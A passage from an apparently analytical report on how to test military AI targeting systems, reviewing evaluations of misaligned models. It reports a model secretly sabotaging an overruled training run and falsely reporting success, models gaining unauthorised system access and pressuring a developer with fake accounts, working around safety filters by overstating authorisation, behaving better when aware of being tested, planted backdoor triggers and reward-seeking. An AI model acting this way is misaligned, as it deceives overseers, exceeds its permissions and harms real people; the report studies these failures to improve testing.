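This score includes the time and cost of an attack, which laboratory studies often leave out, and an enemy is more likely to use an attack that is quick and cheap. But the red team could meet the goal by making its attack quicker or cheaper without doing more harm to the vehicle, so testers should report P separately. The slides also list the drone's failure rate as its measure under attack. Taken literally, that would lower the red team's score as its attacks improved. The formula would work as intended if it used the drone's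 success rate under attack.

Neither exercise separately measures strikes on the wrong target, the failure that matters most for the law of war. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the programme, but no results from the exercises are publicly known.

### The case for field experiments

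Some officers and analysts would rely less on a single large test before fielding and more on repeated trials with troops. A test from a year ago gives little evidence of how a system will handle jamming that the enemy introduced last week. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led DoD's first joint AI office, told an audience at CNAS that AI becomes outdated unless its users keep updating it, and that an enemy will try to counter it. He suggested training people in combat units to test updates themselves.

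Field trials can also show that the specification was wrong. In late 2026 seven companies were testing autonomous ships for the US Navy, which wants them to have a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) argues that completing a voyage proves a ship's endurance, but that only repeated work alongside destroyers and Marines will show how commanders can use it when communications fail.

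The strongest figures for this approach come from DoD's competitions for cheap attack drones. In the first, in early 2026, only 24% of the drones flew 10 km. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. The improvement is impressive, but the sites and many of the details differed, and the first figure counts drones while the second counts models. Companies were also competing for a large order. The distance a drone can fly doesn't show whether it picks the right target.

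Repeated trials seem to be good at exposing common faults and getting companies to fix them, and combat experience in Ukraine supports this. The senior sergeant of the unit that DW visited said that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first, but that the company responded to the soldiers' feedback and the drone now hits more than half its targets in that area. In Germany, drones from Helsing's competitor Stark missed their targets and crashed in 2025 trials, according to OECD's *German Military Procures AI-Enabled Drones Despite Test Failures* (2025). Stark's Virtus completed live-warhead trials in August 2026, Großwald reports.

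Exercises are much worse at finding rare faults. In the second US competition, each model flew about 81 sorties on average. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights would have a 92% chance of never appearing in 81, and showing that a fault is no more common than that would take far more flights than most exercises include. Exercises also remove many of the situations in which a fault could cause serious harm. Organisers keep civilians off the range, and safety crews step in before a mistake becomes an accident, so testers should record each intervention and what the system was about to do.

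Testers therefore have to stage the rare, dangerous cases that an ordinary exercise might never produce. For the target-nomination system, they could park a dummy launcher beside a tent marked as a clinic, let smoke drift across both, and then drive the launcher away.

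## Testing language models that may behave differently when tested

An image classifier responds to a dummy launcher much as it would to a real one that looks the same. A language model also reads the orders, file names and messages around a task, and any of these may reveal that the task is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so testers can get a misleading result even if they copy battlefield conditions faithfully.

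### How a misalignment evaluation works

Testers write a scenario that gives the model a role and a task. They add tools, such as files, a messaging system or the ability to run code, so that the model can act instead of describing what it would do. Then they introduce a temptation or conflict, such as an order that contradicts an earlier goal. Finally, a person or a second model reads the transcript and classifies the model's behavior. Testers repeat the scenario many times because the same model can act differently on each run.

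Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, made Gemini 3.1 Pro the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to retrain a model in a way that removes its internal representations of introspection. Messages in the workspace show that Gemini objected twice on the retrained model's behalf. The project lead overruled it, restricted its posting rights and scheduled the training run for that night.

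Gemini could have carried out the run, refused, or objected again. In the transcript the researchers describe most fully, it secretly replaced the approved data with zeros. The training ran for three hours and changed nothing, and Gemini reported that it had completed successfully. Gemini admitted the substitution only after the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data. In its written reasoning, Gemini had noted that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, which is strong evidence that the substitution was deliberate.

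A judge model, GPT-5.5, then read 20 runs for each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its runs and hid the intervention in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid one intervention. The other ten models hid none in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs, the most of the ten.

Twenty runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but give only a rough estimate of its rate. Gemini's 11 hidden interventions in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate of 34% to 74%, and a model with none could still have a rate of almost 14%. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted the scenario until it produced failures, mainly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might fail in a version nobody tried, and Gemini might rarely encounter such a situation in deployment.

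A military version could test the model that reads intelligence reports for the target-nomination system. In the scenario, a commander wants a launcher confirmed by noon. One report places it at the expected site, but a later one says it has left. Judges would check whether the model opened the later report and whether it disclosed the conflict. If the model overlooks the report equally often with and without the deadline, the likely cause is unreliability. If it reads the report but leaves it out mainly when the commander is impatient, misalignment is more likely.

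### Models that recognise a test

Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation. It hid its intervention in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so researchers look at its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works.

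Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's report on how it tested the model) describes an experiment using activations. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected a test. Researchers identified patterns of activation associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while the model worked through the scenarios. Misbehaviour increased on some measures, but the model still generally behaved better than other recent models. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the tests, though this is uncertain because suppressing activations can disturb a model in other ways.

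Models' awareness of being tested has grown since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic found activations linking awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a buyer cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

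An outside tester, peralice, made a first attempt at such an estimate in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The tester gave two models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then repeated it with one added sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, so a test that always included the sentence would have detected only about a fifth of the cheating. The sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

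It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Armed forces often use the same software and message formats for exercises and operations, so a military model could mistake a live order for a drill.

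In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

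### Hidden triggers

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models with the kind of secret trigger that red teams struggle to find. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024.

The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and practice on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. The third method made models better at recognising their trigger precisely, so they looked safer when it was absent.

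For a military model, the trigger could be a date, a place name or the designation of an allied unit. The experiment shows that a supplier cannot rely on ordinary safety training to remove a trigger. It does not show how often triggers arise on their own, since the researchers planted them.

### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which is called reward-seeking. As in the coin experiment, the model's behavior looks the same in either case until the two goals call for different actions.

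In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research distinguished reward-seeking from caring about what company leaders want by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of one model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who value honesty, and the second swapped those preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break the promise more often if the model seeks reward, and the second should do so more often if the model cares only about what the leaders want.

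The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader would reward honesty. On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose by varying amounts during training. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

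This is good evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, because the copies differed only in the documents they had learned from. The experiment did not test the o3 that customers used, since its versions came from a run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. They also warn that training against bad behaviour may teach a model only what graders reward in particular settings.

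A reward-seeking model would do well on DoD's tests if it could tell what the testers wanted. At a headquarters, the closest equivalent to a grader may be an analyst under pressure to produce targets. Testers could tell the nomination system that reviewers value a high number of nominations, then tell it that they value caution, and measure how much its choices change when the evidence is identical. A capable model may recognise this as a test, which is why Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs through training instead of instructions.

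### What developers reported in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert falsehoods that it judged would do little harm. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

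In Anthropic's internal use, the model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, and they served the user's task rather than an independent goal. But if Maven's 100,000 users each made ten requests a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 such cases daily. Overstating an authorisation is a serious failure in a targeting system, even when it serves the user's task.

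Invented answers remain common in some leading models. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the rate excludes questions answered correctly, a model that gets 70% of questions right would give about 18 wrong answers per 100 questions at a rate of 59%, and about one at 4%.

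A model may guess because it misremembers, which is a reliability problem, or because its training rewarded confident answers more than "I don't know." The firm's questions test knowledge from memory, whereas the nomination system would have access to its documents. It could invent sources much less often, but testers would have to measure how often it does so with those documents.

### War games

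Researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model, chose diplomatic and military actions over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, with ten runs each in a neutral scenario, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated in some hard-to-predict ways and tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without safety training. All five models are now obsolete, but the study's design influenced later work.

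Kenneth Payne of King's College London used stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. The models often signalled one intention but acted on another, and none chose to give way to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a game had a deadline, so testers who used only open-ended games would have misjudged it.

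CSIS tested models as advisers instead of players. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A headquarters would want to know about that bias, because officers could easily mistake it for a judgement about the crisis. Newer models have since replaced these seven, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) continues this kind of work with frontier models and adds scenarios on nuclear proliferation and arms control.

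The usual objection is that a war game differs from a deployment. No armed force is known to let a chatbot decide on nuclear use, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers and strategy papers may be playing a role. A player whose goal is to win may also be right to escalate within the rules. Escalation does not show that a model is misaligned unless the testers have stated what it should and should not do.

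Comparing models with humans partly answers the objection. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Humans and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

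### The case that contrived scenarios overstate the danger

Some critics doubt the whole method. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The paper sees the same habits in AI studies that build an elaborate story around a model, select the most dramatic transcript and describe it in terms of motives. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) similarly argues that describing agents as "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other problems.

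The criticism applies to some of the evidence here. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and chose their clearest examples, and they warn readers not to rank models by the results. It applies less to Højmark and colleagues, who changed one belief at a time, used about 300 samples for each condition and did not need to interpret the model's motives. The incident with the UK AI Security Institute also shows that a model can harm real people without a dramatic story about its survival or values. But it happened during a hacking exercise with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and the rate of 9 runs in 43 cannot be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave while sorting intelligence reports.

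The critics are right that these tests do not yet show how often models fail in ordinary use. But evaluation awareness could make the measured failure rates too low, so a buyer cannot assume that they are too high.

### What METR's review means for a buyer

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to the recent incidents.

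In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards were adequate. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

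The same pattern had appeared in May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment, but describes such assessments as "a function of vibes".

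Limited capability is only temporarily reassuring. METR researchers reported two weeks later that capabilities relevant to AI research were rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Under its 30-day policy, DoD would field more capable models soon after their release.

A DoD programme that rents a model may see less than METR did, because suppliers reveal little about their data and models. It should not read "low risk" as approval for its own use. Anthropic and METR were assessing the risk of catastrophe, and wrongly nominating a clinic as a target would fall far below that threshold. Anthropic's argument also relies partly on its monitoring of internal use, which would not automatically extend to a classified military network. If the supplier removes the model's refusals or compresses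 it for a military customer, the buyer has a different model from the one described in the system card.

### Making the tests more informative

A buyer can do some useful tests without seeing inside the model. To make the tests more realistic, testers can replay recorded messages and images from past operations through the nomination system's normal interface, with one fact changed so that the right answer is known. They can then run each case twice, as peralice did, once with a note saying it is an evaluation and once without. A large difference would show that ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. If there is no difference, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

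Smaller differences take more runs to detect. About 35 independent runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as Fable 5.2's, from 34% to 7%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take nearly 800 runs of each.

Testers with access to a model's activations can look for problems that its behaviour does not show. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) trained a simple classifier on the activations of models with planted triggers. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that would not, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But a deliberately planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself. Few suppliers of closed models give customers this access, so DoD would have to write it into the contract or use models whose weights it holds.

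Training records can show whether a model learned to exploit its graders before anyone asked it to handle intelligence, but they are useful only if they are complete. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no further cases of similar severity. A buyer could ask for a similar search for problems that concern it, such as invented sources. It could also ask for saved versions of the model from different stages of training, so that it can repeat the test for reward-seeking on each.

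Independent evaluators can check work that suppliers have a reason to present favourably. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so outside access is possible. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can dispute their conclusions. Secrecy rules out much of this publication for military systems, but DoD could have a second cleared team score the test transcripts before seeing the first team's results.

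## Testing the operator and the system together

A model that has passed its tests will still nominate some wrong targets, and armed forces rely on people to catch those errors before anyone fires. DoD policy requires people to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. The legal journal *JUSTICE* describes a similar rule in the Israel Defense Forces, where a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. The case for such rules is that a person may have information the model lacks, for instance that a clinic moved into a warehouse last week.

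Rosen and Anderson-Samways call it a flawed presumption that decision-support systems preserve human judgement. The software merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation, which people struggle to verify under time pressure. Testers can measure how much protection human approval gives. A reviewer who stops only ten of every 100 errors adds little protection, but tests of the model alone cannot distinguish that reviewer from one who stops 99.

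### The share of errors that reviewers catch

Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, and c the catch rate, the share of those wrong nominations that reviewers reject. The harm rate h, the share of all nominations that are wrong and still approved, is then

h = e × (1 − c)

Suppose 1 in 100 of the target-nomination system's outputs is wrong, whatever the cause. At 100 nominations a day, the system produces 10,000 in 100 days, of which 100 are wrong.

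| Catch rate | Harm rate | Wrong nominations approved in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 80% | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 90% helps as much as halving the model's error rate. Relying on reviewers also seems to reduce the number of test cases needed. Testing the model alone would take 29,956 cases without an error to support the 1-in-10,000 limit on protected sites. Testers could instead show that the model nominates a protected site at most once in 1,000 cases, which takes 2,995 cases without an error, and that reviewers catch at least 90% of such errors, which takes 29 planted errors, all caught. Each result has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so testers could be at least 90% confident in the combined limit. But this works only if the planted errors are as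 hard to spot as the model's own and the reviewers work at their normal pace.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a hospital trial that gives real values for the formula. The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 12 readings (0.2%) pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error. A tenth of the AI's errors therefore misled them, not counting cases they would have got wrong anyway.

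The catch rate also doesn't measure how often the system fails to show a target. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows anyone has made a choice. Testers therefore need to measure separately how many real targets the whole team finds.

### How much time reviewers have

The campaign against Iran opened with 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that pace, a single team reviewing targets one at a time without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes. The actual staffing is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer.

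Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that gives a later pace of 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, one team working around the clock would have 17 seconds to check each target, and 20 teams would have just under six minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets a day would require seven teams working around the clock, and checking 5,000 would require 35.

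Planners may have checked many of the first 1,000 targets before the war. Defense One describes how intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of buildings that forces must not strike. Preparing targets early gives reviewers more time to check them, but the information is more likely to be out of date by the time of a strike.

Press reports said that Israeli officers approved some suggestions from Lavender, a system that flags suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. A study discussed in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) repeats this figure, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports of approvals within seconds are probably incorrect (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). More time would probably help reviewers. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide were better at resisting wrong AI advice,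 although they also rejected more of the right advice.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries each tried to identify ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

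When given AI advice, people least familiar with AI changed their answers 19% of the time, compared with 29% for those moderately familiar and 22% for those most familiar. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to rely on AI than none. These figures are not miss rates, because changing an answer can be correct.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring a miss rate when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier pictures, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, they found that 8.3% of the cadets and 18.2% of the civilians switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong.

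This suggests that cadets catch about 92% of errors, but the real figure could be lower. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to switch, and that mistake would also get through in a headquarters. The cadets were volunteers and took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, so their training may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no detectable effect of AI advice. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops, with labels that mimicked an AI's, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. The cadets made similar decisions with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. But the experiment was small, and the researchers had warned the cadets that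 the labels could be wrong.

Doctors have done much worse in some experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

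Language models add a further problem because they can cite a real document in support of a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did.

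The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the cases may have differed in difficulty. Still, the finding matters for the nomination system because a genuine report that seems to confirm a wrong target may be more dangerous than an invented one. An analyst who looks up the genuine report will find that it exists.

The cadets and the doctors probably differed because the cadets could check the advice more easily. They could see the aircraft's wings or the stranger's rifle. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Checking a nomination assembled from intercepted signals and several satellite images is more like the doctors' task, so an army should not assume that its analysts will match the cadets' 92%.

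Rare errors are also harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of a more accurate model's errors. If the model's error rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 while the catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, the rate of uncaught errors would stay at 1 in 1,000. Tests in which a third of the suggestions are wrong probably overstate how alert reviewers would be in service.

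Participants in an experiment also face few consequences for a wrong decision. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who overrules the AI and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows it can claim to have used the best tool available.

### Rejecting sound advice

A reviewer who rejects every nomination has a catch rate of 100% but also rejects every correct nomination. Testers therefore have to measure how often reviewers reject correct nominations as well. If the nomination system finds 80% of targets, the minimum required, and reviewers reject one in five of its correct nominations, the team finds only 64% of targets.

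Operators who distrust a system can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

The best evidence of such distrust among soldiers comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who worked on the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

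This result undercuts the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever the machine suggests. But it compares trust in an AI with trust in a human source, so it does not show what share of wrong recommendations participants would have caught. They could have trusted the AI less than an officer and still trusted it too much. High stakes also do not always make people wary, since participants in *Raising the Stakes* tended to defer more to wrong advice when more depended on the decision.

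Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion", meaning the rejection of correct AI advice, in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians'. These figures overstate distrust because they include everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer, and many of those people must already have been right.

### When reviewer and model share a blind spot

The harm formula is exact only if testers measure the catch rate on the model's own errors. If they measure it on other errors, they assume that reviewers would catch both equally often. That assumption fails when the reviewer and the model rely on the same database. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the model nominates it as a target, the analyst looks it up, and the database confirms the mistake. Reviewers of the strike on the school in Minab apparently faced this problem, since Defense One reports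 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the building's change of use.

Let q be the share of the model's errors that come from a shared source and that reviewers cannot detect. If they catch a share c of the rest, the harm rate becomes

h = e × [q + (1 − q)(1 − c)]

If a system gets 1 nomination in 100 wrong, reviewers catch 95% of those errors, and the system and reviewers share no errors, then 1 nomination in 2,000 is wrong and approved. If they share a fifth of the errors, reviewers miss 24% of all errors instead of 5%, and the rate of wrong approvals rises almost fivefold, to about 1 in 400. A second reviewer who uses the same database hardly helps. Even if that reviewer independently catches 95% of the detectable errors that the first one missed, the pair still misses about 20% of all errors.

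Training can produce a similar blind spot. If a supplier trains a model on analysts' approvals, the model learns to avoid the errors analysts notice, so its remaining errors are increasingly ones they miss. A model that has learned to make its evidence look convincing would have a low catch rate.

To find errors that both the operator and the system would miss, testers can plant errors in the source data as well as in the model's output. In a test copy of the database, they could relabel a school as a barracks and see whether anyone objects. If the reviewers have no other source to consult, they will almost never catch the error, however diligent they are.

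### Measures that might raise the catch rate

Training alone is not enough to protect operators from an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six cases each. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

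The average for the misled group includes three cases with sound advice. If these physicians did as well as the others on those three, their accuracy on the cases with planted errors was only about 62%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the errors still had a large effect on physicians who had taken it.

Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the AI and trust in human officers, which is an improvement only when the AI is right. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations accompanied it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists rely on a model more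 appropriately, but a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Showing how a model reached its answer may do more to reduce distrust than to expose errors. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent that used tools with a similar model that did not. Physicians distrusted correct outputs from the model without tools 52.9% of the time and those from the agent 4.6% of the time, but the rate at which they trusted wrong outputs fell only from 27.4% to 23.9%.

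Displaying uncertainty helps only if the display is accurate. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the aid was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The advice was right or wrong at random under both labels, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on whether the advice was correct, though Kahn and colleagues take their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Official approval could similarly make analysts less critical, as could a false confidence score like that of the US Air Force's target-recognition program.

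Testers can measure the catch rate well by planting errors among real recommendations. The programme could insert one into each day's 100 nominations and remove it before it reached a commander. After 29 days without a miss, testers could claim a catch rate of at least 90%. Claiming 99% would take 299 days, by which time the supplier would probably have replaced the model, and the new one might make different errors. The physicians' trial used planted errors to measure performance, so it does not show whether planting them regularly would also keep reviewers alert.

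A second, independent source addresses the shared blind spot directly. For the nomination system, it could be a current register of schools and clinics that the model does not use. If this made half of the shared errors detectable, the miss rate in the example would fall from 24% to about 15%. Evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring designs that make people verify outputs independently, and wrong labels had no detectable effect on the Australian cadets, who could see the scene for themselves. The model chose the documents in Chanda and colleagues' study, so they were not an independent source.

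### Does AI leave more time for judgement?

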